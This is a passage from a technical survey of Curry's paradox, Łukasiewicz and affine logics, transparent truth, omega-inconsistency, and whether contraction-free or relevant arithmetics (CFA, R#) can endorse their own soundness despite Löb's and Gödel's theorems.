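The paradox then returns as a proof of P, because three-valued logic lets a reasoner shorten three nested conditionals to two. If L is equivalent to L → (L → P), then L → L becomes L → (L → (L → P)), which shortens to L → (L → P). This is equivalent to L, so L is also proved, and using it to detach the two antecedents of L → (L → P) gives P.

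Bacon (2011) states the general result in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*. With n + 1 equally spaced values, a reasoner can shorten n + 1 nested conditionals to n, and can then prove P using a sentence equivalent to n nested conditionals from itself to P. When P is ⊥, such a sentence needs the value n/(n + 1), which that logic lacks. With any larger finite number of values, the same problem arises for a sentence with more nested conditionals, so avoiding it requires infinitely many values.

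Even with infinitely many values, the language cannot have a connective that means "fully true", with value 1 when A has value 1 and value 0 otherwise. If it did, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not fully true" would have no possible value. The connectives in the table avoid this because small changes in the values of the parts make only small changes in the value of the whole.

### Adding truth to classical arithmetic

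Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, found that the Peano axioms have the same arithmetical consequences in this logic as in classical logic, provided that induction is stated as a rule. Induction can be used to prove that any two numbers are either equal or not equal. Every arithmetical sentence then obeys the law of excluded middle, because connectives and quantifiers applied to formulas with values of 0 or 1 only produce formulas with those values. Reasoning about numbers alone can therefore use contraction freely.

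Prov(A) is a statement about numbers, so contraction applies to it too, and Löb's theorem holds here as it does in Peano arithmetic, even for sentences that contain the truth predicate. The theory therefore cannot have the whole reflection schema for its own proofs.

In *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000) studied adding a predicate T to arithmetic, with T(A) ↔ A for every sentence A, including sentences that contain T. Sentences with T may take intermediate values. Equivalent sentences can replace each other in this logic, so T is transparent.

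The theory is consistent. *Minutes* (Clemens 2008), from a seminar on the two papers, outlines the proof. A derivation of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the new axioms, say those for A₁, …, Aₙ. The proof keeps the ordinary numbers, starts from a guess at the values of T(A₁), …, T(Aₙ), and gives T the value 0 for everything else. The guess determines the values of A₁, …, Aₙ, which have to match it. For the Liar, a guess of x gives 1 − x, so 1/2 matches. In general, the possible guesses form an n-dimensional cube, and the calculation is a continuous function from the cube to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a function leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is a guess that matches.

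The proof also shows that the theory proves only true sentences of plain arithmetic, meaning sentences without T. Each proof uses only finitely many axioms about truth, and those axioms have a model on the ordinary numbers, so the sentence proved is true. But the fixed-point argument works only for finitely many axioms at a time, and all of them together have no model on the ordinary numbers.

### A sentence with no value on the ordinary numbers

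Bacon's version of the example extends Moh's sentences to an unspecified number of conditionals. Let M be a sentence equivalent to ∃nT(Cₙ), or "Cₙ is true for some n", where C₁ is M → ⊥, C₂ is M → (M → ⊥), and so on. If M has value a, then Cₙ has value min(1, n(1 − a)).

| M | C₁ | C₂ | C₁₀₀ | ∃nT(Cₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
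| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last columns should agree but never do. If M falls short of 1 by any amount, enough conditionals add up the shortfall until some Cₙ has value 1, which gives M value 1 as well. But if M has value 1, every Cₙ has value 0, and so does M. Restall's original sentence amounts to "for some n, the fusion of n copies of this sentence is not true", and it leads to the same calculation.

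The theory does have models with extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. In each of these models, M has value 1 and T(Cₙ) has value 0 for every ordinary n, but "some Cₙ is true" still has value 1 because of the extra elements. The theory is therefore omega-inconsistent, if its consequences are the sentences that have value 1 in all its models. "Some Cₙ is true" is then a consequence, and so is "Cₙ is not true" for each particular n. Allowing values infinitesimally below 1 would not give the theory a model with only the ordinary numbers, because no ordinary number of conditionals can add up an infinitesimal shortfall to anything larger than an infinitesimal.

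The problem is worse under Zardini's reading of the quantifiers, on which "all" is an infinite fusion and "some" is the corresponding disjunction. Fjellstad and Olsen (2020) show in *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-models* that interpreting the quantifiers this way in Łukasiewicz's logic yields models that are inconsistent with transparent truth.

No system of proof can derive everything that holds in all models of this kind. Goldstern (1997), in *The Complexity of Fuzzy Logic*, showed that even the valid sentences of Łukasiewicz logic with quantifiers are too complex for any proof system to capture exactly. Bacon nevertheless found a short derivation of M:

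1. T(M) → ∃nT(Cₙ) (from the choice of M)
2. ∃n(T(M) → T(Cₙ)) (from 1, moving the quantifier outwards)
3. ∃nT(Cₙ₊₁) (from 2, since Cₙ₊₁ is M → Cₙ)
4. M (from 3 and the choice of M)

Bacon blames line 2, which relies on a principle that moves from "if the money is missing, someone took it" to "there is someone who took it if the money is missing". In Łukasiewicz logic, this principle follows from two laws together. The first is that not-not-A implies A, and the second is that, of any two sentences, at least one implies the other. Bacon shows that a logic with only one of these laws need not contain the principle. Dropping the second law leaves a form of affine logic. He does not show that either weaker logic can combine transparent truth with the ordinary numbers.

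### Endorsing inferences one at a time

Line 3 of the derivation also needs a general law about truth, because n there stands for an unspecified number. For any two particular sentences A and B, the theory proves T(A → B) ↔ (T(A) → T(B)), since T is transparent. The general law makes this claim about all sentences in a single statement. It doesn't follow from its instances, and Hájek and colleagues showed that adding general laws of this kind for the connectives makes the theory inconsistent. Smith mentions a further condition, that induction must apply to formulas containing T. Continuing the derivation shows where induction comes in:

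5. T(M) (from 4)
6. ¬T(C₁) (from 4, since C₁ is M → ⊥)
7. For every n, T(Cₙ₊₁) → T(Cₙ) (from 5, by the general law)
8. For every n, ¬T(Cₙ) (from 6 and 7, by induction)
9. ¬M (from 8 and the choice of M)

Lines 4 and 9 contradict each other. The contradiction follows from T(A) ↔ A for each sentence A, the general law for the conditional, and induction for formulas containing T. Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, state that the general law for negation would also be enough by itself. That seems mistaken. The fixed-point argument still works with that law, because any number of negations turns a value x into either x or 1 − x, so no shortfall builds up.

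Read from left to right, the general law for the conditional states that detachment preserves truth, for all sentences at once: if x → y and x are both true, with "and" read as fusion, then y is true. Line 7 uses this claim. Read from right to left, the law is the corresponding claim about conditional proof, which line 3 uses.

A reasoner limited to finite proofs could consistently add just the claim about detachment. In the fixed-point argument, the list can include the parts of every conditional on it. The claim then holds for conditionals on the list, and it holds for all others because T has value 0 for them.

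The reasoner can thus endorse each of its inferences separately, but it cannot assert the general law. It also cannot assert that everything it proves is true, because together with T(A) → A this would give it the whole reflection schema, which Löb's theorem rules out. Endorsing detachment in general does not lead to that schema, because the induction on the length of proofs fails for the same reason as in affine logic.

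### Whether such a theory can be trusted about numbers

Classical theories of truth can also be omega-inconsistent. Vann McGee showed in 1985 that a broad family of truth theories has this defect, and *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017) derives his result from Löb's theorem. One of these theories is FS, a classical theory due to Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard. FS has general laws for truth and the connectives, along with rules for inferring T(A) from a proof of A and A from a proof of T(A). McGee's sentence for FS amounts to "for some n, prefixing this sentence n times with 'it is true that' gives an untrue sentence". FS proves this sentence, but for each n it also proves that the version with n prefixes is true.

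Barrio and Da Re argue that no such theory should be accepted. Adding a truth predicate to arithmetic should not change what arithmetic is about, but these theories hold only in structures with extra elements, so they cannot be about the natural numbers alone. The truth predicate also applies to objects that are not codes of sentences. Even the arithmetical formula for "x is a sentence" applies to some of the extra elements, so the theory misdescribes its own language.

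Their most telling argument, about self-endorsement, is that FS proves that each of its theorems is true, yet also proves that not everything it proves is true. Anyone who accepts FS therefore either believes that it is unsound or rejects one of its theorems.

Defenders of these theories reply that omega-inconsistency does limited harm. Sheard does not regard it as a significant obstacle to using them. Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten point out that it affects only self-referential sentences about truth, where intuitions are of little use anyway. Barrio and Da Re answer that people have firm views about whether a theory they accept is sound.

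Shunsuke Yatabe makes a bolder defence, tracing omega-inconsistency to a truth predicate's power to define sentences by a process that never ends, much as computer scientists define infinite streams of data. Since such definitions are useful, he treats the extra numbers as a secondary problem. But these definitions do not always require extra numbers. Barrio and Da Re give the example of a sentence equivalent to "every result of prefixing this sentence with 'it is true that' is true", which causes no problems when the only numbers are the ordinary ones.

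The defenders are right that the theory of Hájek and colleagues, unlike Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's omega-inconsistent theories, proves no false statement about numbers alone. But it becomes unreliable when it uses T to make a claim about unboundedly many sentences, because "some sentence in this list is true" may hold in all its models when no sentence in the list is true. Claims about the soundness of one's own proofs have the same general form, so confining the errors to such claims does little to help a reasoner that wants to endorse itself.

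The defence also depends on the language of arithmetic being first-order, which means it quantifies only over numbers. A second-order language also quantifies over sets of numbers, and its axioms can rule out the extra elements. Barrio and Picollo (2013), in *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth in Second-Order Languages*, show that omega-inconsistent truth theories have no models in second-order arithmetic.

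Field kept the ordinary objects by removing the quantifiers. He proved that a language with self-reference but without quantifiers or definite descriptions can have a transparent truth predicate T in Łukasiewicz logic, while every sentence without T keeps its classical value. One can still construct Liar and Curry sentences, which take intermediate values, but not M. Smith regards removing quantifiers as a drastic loss of expressive power. Without them, a reasoner also cannot make general statements about its own proofs. Field later developed a different conditional for languages with quantifiers.

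## A provability predicate without contraction

The theories of truth in the last two sections do not prove the reflection schema for their own proofs. The affine theory has no predicate for its proofs, and in Łukasiewicz arithmetic Prov(A) contracts, so Löb's theorem holds. A theory that proves the whole schema would need a provability predicate that does not contract. In affine logic a predicate can obey the required laws, but nobody has found an arithmetic whose own provability predicate does so. The main difficulty is that ordinary reasoning about numbers brings contraction back.

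### Whether provable sentences are true by definition

In his 2021 essay for Inference, Priest argues that the instances of the schema Prov(A) → A seem true by the meaning of "prove", since to prove a statement is to establish it, and nobody can establish a falsehood. A good theory of arithmetic should therefore prove the schema, so it must block Löb's proof by giving up contraction or detachment. Priest finds contraction more dubious, but he prefers to give up detachment because he suspects that many standard results about numbers would have no proof without contraction.

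The classical reply is that the schema is true but unprovable. Zach Weber, in a letter to Inference about Priest's essay, observes that this reply uses "provable" in two senses, because it says we cannot prove in one sense that everything provable in the other is true. He thinks this only postpones the problem, since the same question arises about the first sense. He adds that Gödel seems to rely on the truth of whatever is provable, without distinguishing two senses, to show that some truths are unprovable.

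Field gives a reason to accept the two senses. A formal theory that captured all our informal reasoning would be so complex that we could almost certainly never recognize it as correct. Any theory whose proofs we recognize as valid is weaker than our reasoning, and we may be able to prove that theory sound. Reflection then holds for its provability predicate, but necessitation fails, because we can prove things that are not provable in the weaker theory.

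Priest's argument from meaning works best for "prove" in the ordinary sense. "Derivable from these axioms" does not imply truth by its meaning, since a theory with a false axiom derives falsehoods. But the ordinary notion also seems to obey necessitation, because someone who has proved a statement can point to the proof and conclude that it is provable. Reflection and necessitation are the principles behind the Knower paradox, so someone who insists on a single notion of proof has good reason to change the logic.

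### Löb's proof without contraction

Let G be a sentence equivalent to Prov(G) → A. Without contraction, Löb's proof gets only as far as Prov(G) → (Prov(G) → Prov(A)). Assuming Prov(A) → A then gives Prov(G) → (Prov(G) → A), which is equivalent to Prov(G) → G. The argument therefore derives reflection for G from reflection for A, but it does not prove A.

For any single sentence G, Łukasiewicz's three-valued table, with values 0, 1/2 and 1, rules out any other derivation too. *An Exploration of Contraction Free Arithmetic* (Ghosh 2024) uses this table to show that various classical laws have no proof in affine logic. Every theorem of affine propositional logic has value 1, and detachment preserves that value.

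To apply the table here, let Prov(A) always have the same value as A. Reflection then has value 1, as do the second and third derivability conditions, and necessitation never lowers a value. Let P have value 0 and G have value 1/2. Then Prov(G) → P has value 1/2, so G ↔ (Prov(G) → P) has value 1. All the assumptions have value 1 and P has value 0, so P cannot be derived from them.

The affine theory of truth covers all self-referential sentences at once. Its truth predicate satisfies reflection and all three derivability conditions, and Nicolai and colleagues proved that the theory is not trivial. The theory also proves T(⊥) → ⊥, which is the statement of consistency with T in place of Prov. But T also satisfies A → T(A), as does Prov in the three-valued check. For provability, this would mean every truth has a proof. Both checks therefore show that the laws are compatible, but not that a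 predicate about proofs can satisfy them.

### What Gödel's argument requires

In *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016), Lev Beklemishev and Daniyar Shamkanov ask how little logic the theorem needs. Their most general version does not assume that the language has a conditional or negation. It has only a relation of derivability, a provable sentence ⊤, a contradiction ⊥, and two operators. □x means that x is provable, and ⊠x means that x is refutable, so ⊠⊤ is a statement of inconsistency. They assume four conditions:

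1. If y is derivable from x, then □y is derivable from □x, and ⊠x from ⊠y.
2. ⊠⊥ is provable.
3. If □y and ⊠y are both derivable from x, then ⊠⊤ is derivable from x.
4. □⊠x is derivable from ⊠x.

Instead of Gödel's sentence, this version uses an idea of Robert Jeroslow's, a sentence p that is equivalent to its own refutability, ⊠p:

1. From p, derive ⊠p. (the choice of p)
2. From p, derive □⊠p, and therefore □p. (line 1 and conditions 4 and 1)
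3. From p, derive ⊠⊤. (lines 1 and 2 and condition 3)
4. Suppose the system proves its consistency, so that ⊥ is derivable from ⊠⊤. Then ⊥ is derivable from p. (line 3)
5. From ⊠⊥, derive ⊠p, then p, then ⊥. (line 4 and condition 1)
6. ⊥ is provable. (line 5 and condition 2)

A consistent system that meets the conditions and contains such a sentence therefore cannot prove its own consistency. The derivation relies on contraction in line 3, which uses p twice, once to obtain ⊠p and once to obtain □p.

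In a logic with a conditional, one can define ⊠A as □(A → ⊥). Beklemishev and Shamkanov show that conditions 1, 2 and 4 then follow from the derivability conditions without contraction, and only condition 3 needs contraction. The sentence p is equivalent to ⊠p, which begins with □, so the argument needs only what they call □-contraction, which is contraction for sentences of that form. Löb's proof also needs only □-contraction, since the only assumption it contracts is Prov(G).

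The rule for □ that restored Löb's theorem in affine logic contains □-contraction, because it lets one assumption □B stand for both B and □B. Beklemishev and Shamkanov's version lets the assumption stand for either, but not both. This version is equivalent to the derivability conditions and involves no contraction.

One could instead keep the logic and weaken the derivability conditions, but Kurahashi (2025) shows in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* that several weaker principles are enough to prove the theorem.

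### A system in which the argument fails

Beklemishev and Shamkanov then build a modal system, S, from affine logic and their rule for □. S also has an operator that creates self-referential sentences. For any formula A(x) in which x occurs only inside □, the operator supplies a sentence D equivalent to A(D). S therefore contains Gödel's sentence, Henkin's sentence and many others without any coding in arithmetic.

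One can eliminate cuts from proofs in S for much the same reason as in the affine theory of truth, so one can check that certain sentences have no proof. Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H. A cut-free proof of H would have to derive H from □H, and □H from a proof of H. The shortest such proof would then contain a shorter one, so H has no proof. S does prove □H → H, so Löb's theorem fails. S also does not prove □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, the second incompleteness theorem stated inside S: if S proves its own consistency, then S is inconsistent.

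In classical arithmetic, all sentences equivalent to their own unprovability are equivalent to each other. S has infinitely many such sentences, no two of which are equivalent, and the same is true of Henkin sentences, which are equivalent to their own provability. These differences have little mathematical content. They arise because S has no rule for renaming variables, so two sentences can fail to be equivalent in S merely because one uses the letter x and the other y.

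Beklemishev and Shamkanov call S a toy example. Its □ is a symbol governed by rules, not a formula that describes the proofs of S, and its self-referential sentences come from an added operator. S also does not endorse itself, since it does not prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥, and so does not prove reflection for ⊥. They believe that an extension of S with a connective like linear logic's ! would prove its own consistency, but they have not confirmed this. Reading □ as transparent truth suggests that one could add reflection to S without making it trivial. The extended system would then immediately prove its own consistency, but nothing would connect its □ with proofs.

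They conclude that convincing mathematical examples are still missing. Shamkanov had studied one arithmetic based on affine logic, but □-contraction held in it, so Gödel's argument still applied.

### How much arithmetic survives

Ghosh's thesis, which Beklemishev and Shamkanov supervised, develops Contraction Free Arithmetic (CFA). CFA has the usual axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, but it states mathematical induction as a rule of inference. To conclude that every number has a property, a reasoner must prove that 0 has it and that n + 1 has it if n does, and neither proof may depend on further assumptions.

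Stating induction as a single conditional would restore contraction. Take any sentence B, and let A(x) be a formula that amounts to B when x is 1, to B ∘ B when x is 2, and to a trivial truth for every other x. For any x, one use of B is enough to get from A(x) to A(x + 1), so B implies that for every x, if A(x), then A(x + 1). Since A(0) is trivial, induction gives A(2), so B implies B ∘ B. Getting from 0 to 2 uses B twice, but the conditional form of induction requires B only once. Contraction then holds for every sentence, and CFA becomes Peano arithmetic.

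*Information Propagation and Contraction in Functional Interpretations* (2026) restricts induction for the same reason in an affine arithmetic that also has functions as objects. Grišin found in *Predicate and set-theoretic calculi based on logic without contractions* (1982) that extensionality has a similar effect in set theory.

With the rule, CFA is weaker than Peano arithmetic but still substantial. Ordinary conjunction is not a basic connective, but A ∧ B can be defined as "for every x, (if x = 0, then A) ∘ (if x ≠ 0, then B)". A reasoner who assumes this formula can use only one instance of it, choosing 0 to get A or another number to get B. Ordinary "or" can be defined similarly.

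CFA proves that every number either is or is not 0, using this ordinary "or", and it proves the same for all equations. Any sentence A that obeys excluded middle in this form also contracts, meaning that A implies A ∘ A. To see this, assume A and consider both cases. If A is true, the case and the assumption each supply a copy of A, which gives A ∘ A. If A is false, the assumption contradicts the case, so anything follows, including A ∘ A. Ghosh extends these results to all bounded formulas, whose quantifiers range only up to a stated limit, so a finite search settles them. For these formulas, CFA also proves induction as a single conditional.

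It follows that CFA proves much of what can be proved in classical bounded arithmetic, which has induction only for bounded formulas. This includes every theorem of the form "for every x there is a y such that F(x, y)", where F is bounded, once fusion replaces ordinary conjunction. CFA can also prove that more computable functions have a value for every input. The functions for which it can prove this are exactly the primitive recursive ones, such as powers and factorials, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Peano arithmetic proves that the Ackermann function always has a value, but CFA cannot, because that function grows faster than any primitive recursive function.

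Priest was therefore right to suspect that giving up contraction would mean losing theorems, but the known losses lie beyond most everyday calculation. How CFA compares with classical theories that have the same provably total functions is still open. Arithmetic can remain consistent when contraction is added. *Peano Arithmetic and μMALL* (2023) starts from a consistent arithmetic in linear logic and adds contraction and a rule allowing unused assumptions. The resulting system is still consistent and contains Peano arithmetic. Adding contraction does produce inconsistency in related systems that allow negation inside self-referential definitions.

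### Why provability contracts again

CFA can represent its own proofs because it can code finite sequences of numbers in the same way as bounded arithmetic. Prov(A) means "there is a number n that codes a proof of A". For any such n, the statement that n codes a proof of A is a bounded formula, so it contracts, and each copy implies Prov(A). Prov(A) therefore implies Prov(A) ∘ Prov(A), which is □-contraction.

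Ghosh therefore expects Gödel's second theorem to hold for CFA, but has not proved it. A proof still requires a diagonal lemma and the derivability conditions. Necessitation is easy to establish, because CFA proves every true sentence of the form "there is a number n such that F(n)" with F bounded. If diagonalization works too, CFA cannot adopt reflection for its own proofs, including proofs that use the new axioms, because the derivation in the Knower paradox would need contraction only for Prov(G), which CFA allows.

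This obstacle can arise without induction. Grišin showed, in the argument about sets described earlier, that identity statements contract if equals can replace each other everywhere. Suppose a theory has a symbol for a function c that checks proofs, with c(n, a) = 0 exactly when n codes a proof of the sentence with number a. Prov(A) is then "for some n, c(n, a) = 0", where a is the number of A. The equation contracts, so Prov(A) does too. A theory therefore has □-contraction if it expresses provability this way and keeps the usual law of identity.

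This casts doubt on Field's concession that a weak arithmetic without structural contraction could postulate its own soundness. Such an arithmetic must also be unable to prove that Prov contracts. Restricting reasoning about equations is one way to ensure this, and treating provability as a primitive predicate, like T in the affine theory of truth, is another. A reasoner with such a predicate could assert that whatever is provable is true, but it could not also assert that "provable" means that a number coding a proof exists. That equivalence would make the predicate contract, and with diagonalization the theory would prove everything. The reasoner therefore could not apply the reflection schema to its proofs as arithmetic describes them.

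Weakening the arithmetic instead of the logic gives more assurance about consistency. Dan Willard studies classical theories that do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Some of them can prove their own consistency for restricted kinds of proof, such as those without cuts. If they also do not prove that every two numbers have a sum, they can prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs. They still cannot prove the reflection schema, only an approximation to it.

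Weber is more hopeful than Field about arithmetic without contraction. In his letter he grants that the challenges may be insurmountable, but he denies that the amount of work is an objection. Today's understanding of arithmetic, he points out, did not come quickly or easily either. Weber and Cano-Jorge, in *A note on the logic of Turing's halting paradox* (2025), extend the question to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every program halts. Given such a program, one could write another that halts on a program's code exactly when that program does not halt on its own code. Running the new program on its own code leads to a contradiction. Their reconstruction twice uses the assumption that the new program halts on its own code, so restricting contraction is one way to block the argument. They describe the prospects for a theory of computability that accepts such contradictions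 as mostly undeveloped. In CFA, however, "this program halts" amounts to "there is a number that codes a completed run", so it contracts for the same reason as Prov(A).

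## Relevant logics and relevant arithmetic

Relevant logics arose from an objection to classical logic's treatment of "if", not from concerns about self-reference. In classical logic a conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false or its consequent is true, so a contradiction implies everything and anything implies a truth. Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap, who developed the best-known relevant logics from the late 1950s onwards, required a proof of A → B to use A in reaching B. In their propositional logics, A → B is a theorem only if A and B share a sentence letter. These requirements exclude both (A ∧ ¬A) → B and A → (B → A).

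Meyer (2021), in *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly*, a typescript from 1976, describes the difference between the classical and relevant conditionals as one between facts and laws. The classical "if A then B" amounts to "not-A or B", which merely combines two facts, while the relevant conditional requires a connection between them. Since 0 = 2 is false, "if 0 = 2 then 0 = 1" is classically true. But someone who imagined that 0 and 2 were the same number would have no reason to conclude that 0 and 1 were the same too. The equation 0 = 2 holds and 0 = 1 does not in arithmetic modulo 2, which has only the numbers 0 and 1 and in which 1 + 1 = 0.

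Because relevant logics are paraconsistent, they seemed to offer a way to tolerate the contradictions produced by the Liar and Russell's set. Meyer, who credits Belnap with the idea, compares a contradiction in everyday language to a flea bite, made serious only by the classical rule that a contradiction implies everything.

### Relevance does not block the Curry argument

In Anderson and Belnap's logic R, a reasoner may use an assumption twice but may not leave it unused, whereas affine logic allows the reverse. The Curry argument uses its supposition twice and leaves nothing unused, so the relevance requirement does not block it. R has the contraction law, and with transparent truth it proves every sentence. The same is true of E, which Meyer and Restall (1999) describe in *“Strenge” Arithmetics* as a logic of necessity as well as relevance.

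A reasoner can adopt the contraction law without noticing. Meyer's axioms for R omit contraction but include reductio, (A → ¬A) → ¬A, by which a sentence that implies its own negation is false. Since R defines the fusion A ∘ B as ¬(A → ¬B), contraposing reductio gives A → (A ∘ A), which allows a single assumption of A to be used twice.

### Excluded middle in place of contraction

The logic RW is R without the contraction law, and it also lacks pseudo modus ponens. Every theorem of RW holds in Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic, so the consistency proof of Hájek and colleagues shows that a transparent truth predicate can be added to RW without making it trivial.

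RW does not prove excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A, although R does. Relevant logicians mostly did not object to excluded middle, so adding it to RW was natural, and the result is the logic RWX. In 1989 John Slaney proved that RWX becomes trivial when naive comprehension is added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Slaney describes a logic that fails in this way as not "Curry paraconsistent".

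The failure has a short derivation for truth. Let ⊥ be "every sentence is true", which implies every sentence if truth is transparent, and let K be equivalent to K → ⊥:

1. K → (K → ⊥) (from the choice of K)
2. K → ¬K (from 1, since K → ⊥ implies ¬K)
3. ¬K (from K ∨ ¬K, since by 2 both halves imply ¬K)
4. ¬(K → ⊥) (from 3, replacing K)
5. K ∘ ¬⊥ (from 4, by the definition of fusion)
6. (K ∘ ¬⊥) ∘ (K ∘ ¬⊥) (from 5, used twice)
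7. (K ∘ K) ∘ (¬⊥ ∘ ¬⊥) (from 6, by reordering)
8. ⊥ (from 7, since K ∘ K implies ⊥ by line 1, and ⊥ fused with anything implies ⊥)

Line 6 does not contract an assumption, because line 5 is a theorem and a reasoner may repeat theorems. Excluded middle yields a theorem containing K, and repeating that theorem provides the two uses of K that the Curry argument needs.

### Brady's models

In 1983 the logician Ross Brady proved that naive set theory is consistent in another relevant logic without contraction. In 1989 he proved a weaker result for DK, a relevant logic that also lacks contraction but includes excluded middle. Naive set theory in DK is inconsistent, because it proves that Russell's set both is and is not a member of itself, but it is non-trivial, meaning that it does not prove everything. Transparent truth is again a special case of membership.

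DK avoids the derivation above because it does not allow the inference from A → (B → C) to B → (A → C). RW does allow this inference, and lines 2 and 7 depend on it.

Brady's method builds a model in stages. In a simplified version, every conditional counts as true at stage 0. At each later stage, a conditional counts as true only if its consequent was at least as true as its antecedent at every earlier stage. Once a conditional stops counting as true, it never counts as true again, so the truth values of conditionals eventually stop changing. Sentences such as the Liar get a third truth value.

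At stage 0 of the construction, K → ⊥ counts as true, so the Curry sentence K does too. At stage 1, K → ⊥ fails because K was true at stage 0 and ⊥ was not. K therefore fails as well, and neither becomes true again. But K → (K → ⊥) always counts as true, because K and K → ⊥ have the same value at every stage, so the contraction law fails. Pseudo modus ponens fails because K ∧ (K → ⊥) was true at stage 0 and ⊥ was not. Detachment still works once the values have settled, since a conditional that is true then has passed the test at the settled stages too.

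A reasoner that uses DK therefore cannot assert that detachment preserves truth, if it combines the premises with ordinary conjunction. In affine logic and RW it could use fusion instead, but in DK fusion would restore the paradox. Bimbó recounts a derivation that shows why. It uses conjunctive syllogism, a law of DK: ((A → B) ∧ (B → C)) → (A → C). It also uses the standard law for fusion, that (A ∘ B) → C is equivalent to A → (B → C). Let N be equivalent to (N ∘ N) → P:

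1. N → ((N ∘ N) → P) (from the choice of N)
2. N → (N → (N ∘ N)) (from (N ∘ N) → (N ∘ N), by the law for fusion)
3. N → (N → P) (from 1 and 2, by conjunctive syllogism)
4. (N ∘ N) → P (from 3, by the law for fusion)
5. N (from 4 and the choice of N)
6. P (from 3 and 5, detaching twice)

No axiom of contraction appears, but in line 3 both premises of the syllogism come from a single N. The table compares the logics, and its fusion column shows whether each one has a connective that obeys the standard law.

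| Logic | Contraction law | Excluded middle | Fusion | With transparent truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trivial |
| RW | No | No | Yes | Not trivial |
| RWX | No | Yes | Yes | Trivial |
| DK | No | Yes | No | Not trivial |

### Arithmetic in R

In the 1970s Meyer proposed R#, a relevant arithmetic that combines the usual Peano axioms with the logic R. It keeps contraction but has no truth predicate, so it does not contain the Curry sentences that would make R trivial.

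R# distinguishes among false equations, which in classical arithmetic all imply everything. Slaney (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory*, reports that R# proves a = b → c = d, for particular numbers, exactly when the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d. So 0 = 2 implies 0 = 4 but not 0 = 1, and 0 = 1 implies every equation. Deriving 0 = 4 from 0 = 2 involves adding the equation to itself, which uses it twice. Slaney, Meyer and Restall showed in 1998 that without contraction, one equation implies another only if the two differences are equal.

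Meyer found an elementary proof that R# does not prove 0 = 1. It uses a model with the two numbers of arithmetic modulo 2 and three truth values, which rank from lowest to highest as "false", "both" and "true". A sentence with either of the top two values counts as true. The rules are these:

- An equation has the value "both" if it holds modulo 2, and "false" otherwise.
- Negation exchanges "true" and "false" and leaves "both" unchanged.
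- A conjunction takes the lower value of its parts, and "for every x" takes the lowest value among the instances for 0 and 1.
- A conditional is "false" if its antecedent ranks above its consequent. Otherwise it counts as true.

All the axioms of R# count as true in this model. This includes the axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number, even though the successor of 1 is 0 modulo 2. The equation 0 = 1 + 1 has the value "both", so its negation also has that value and counts as true. Detachment from sentences that count as true yields only sentences that count as true, because a conditional that counts as true never has a consequent ranked below its antecedent. So every theorem counts as true. The equation 0 = 1 has the value "false", so it is not a theorem.

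The same method excludes every other false equation, using a modulus that does not divide the difference between the equation's two sides. For example, 2 + 2 = 6 holds modulo 2 but fails modulo 3.

The argument fails for classical arithmetic because disjunctive syllogism, the rule that B follows from A ∨ B and ¬A, is invalid in the model. If A is 0 = 0 and B is 0 = 1, the premises each have the value "both" and the conclusion has the value "false".

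### Whether this escapes Gödel's second theorem

In the 1920s David Hilbert asked for a finitary proof that mathematics is reliable, meaning one that uses only concrete reasoning about finite objects. Most logicians think Gödel's second theorem shows that this is impossible even for arithmetic. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, another typescript from 1976, Meyer (2021) claimed that the argument about R# "repeals" the theorem and reinstates Hilbert's programme. He added that anyone who can count to 3 will recognize the proof as correct.

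The typescript itself describes the correction as philosophical, not technical. It does not dispute that classical arithmetic has an unprovable sentence expressing its consistency. Meyer's point is that "consistent" has several meanings, which classical logic runs together. Meyer, in *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##*, lists six, from weakest to strongest:

1. Some sentence has no proof.
2. 0 = 1 has no proof.
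3. No incorrect numerical equation has a proof.
4. No incorrect algebraic identity has a proof.
5. 0 ≠ 0 has no proof.
6. No sentence has a proof if its negation has one.

In classical logic these are equivalent, because a single contradiction would prove everything. For R#, finite models establish the first four. They cannot establish the fifth, because 0 ≠ 0 has the value "both" in all of them, and they cannot establish the sixth either.

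The last two are still as hard to prove as before. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, R# would prove 0 ≠ 0, and any contradiction in R# would also be one in Peano arithmetic, so the consistency of R# is equivalent to that of Peano arithmetic. In *Inconsistent Models for Relevant Arithmetics*, Meyer and Mortensen therefore claim only that the result escapes "incautious formulations" of Gödel's theorem. There is still a finitary proof that calculation in R# never gives a wrong answer, which Hilbert would have valued.

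Meyer's argument only involves calculating truth values, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out and prove that R# has no proof of 0 = 1. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, since R# is a different theory. Meyer also says that R# can prove the same statement about itself, because the reasoning is elementary, and Slaney describes the methods as representable inside the system. But R# lacks some theorems of Peano arithmetic, so the fact that an argument is elementary by classical standards does not show that R# can carry it out.

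Slaney gives an exact translation from Peano arithmetic into R#. If A is a sentence without →, Peano arithmetic proves A exactly when R# proves "A or 0 ≠ 0". Peano arithmetic proves that R# has no proof of 0 = 1, so R# proves "either R# has no proof of 0 = 1, or 0 ≠ 0". A classical reasoner would drop "0 ≠ 0" and conclude that R# has no proof of 0 = 1, but that step uses disjunctive syllogism, which is not a rule of R#.

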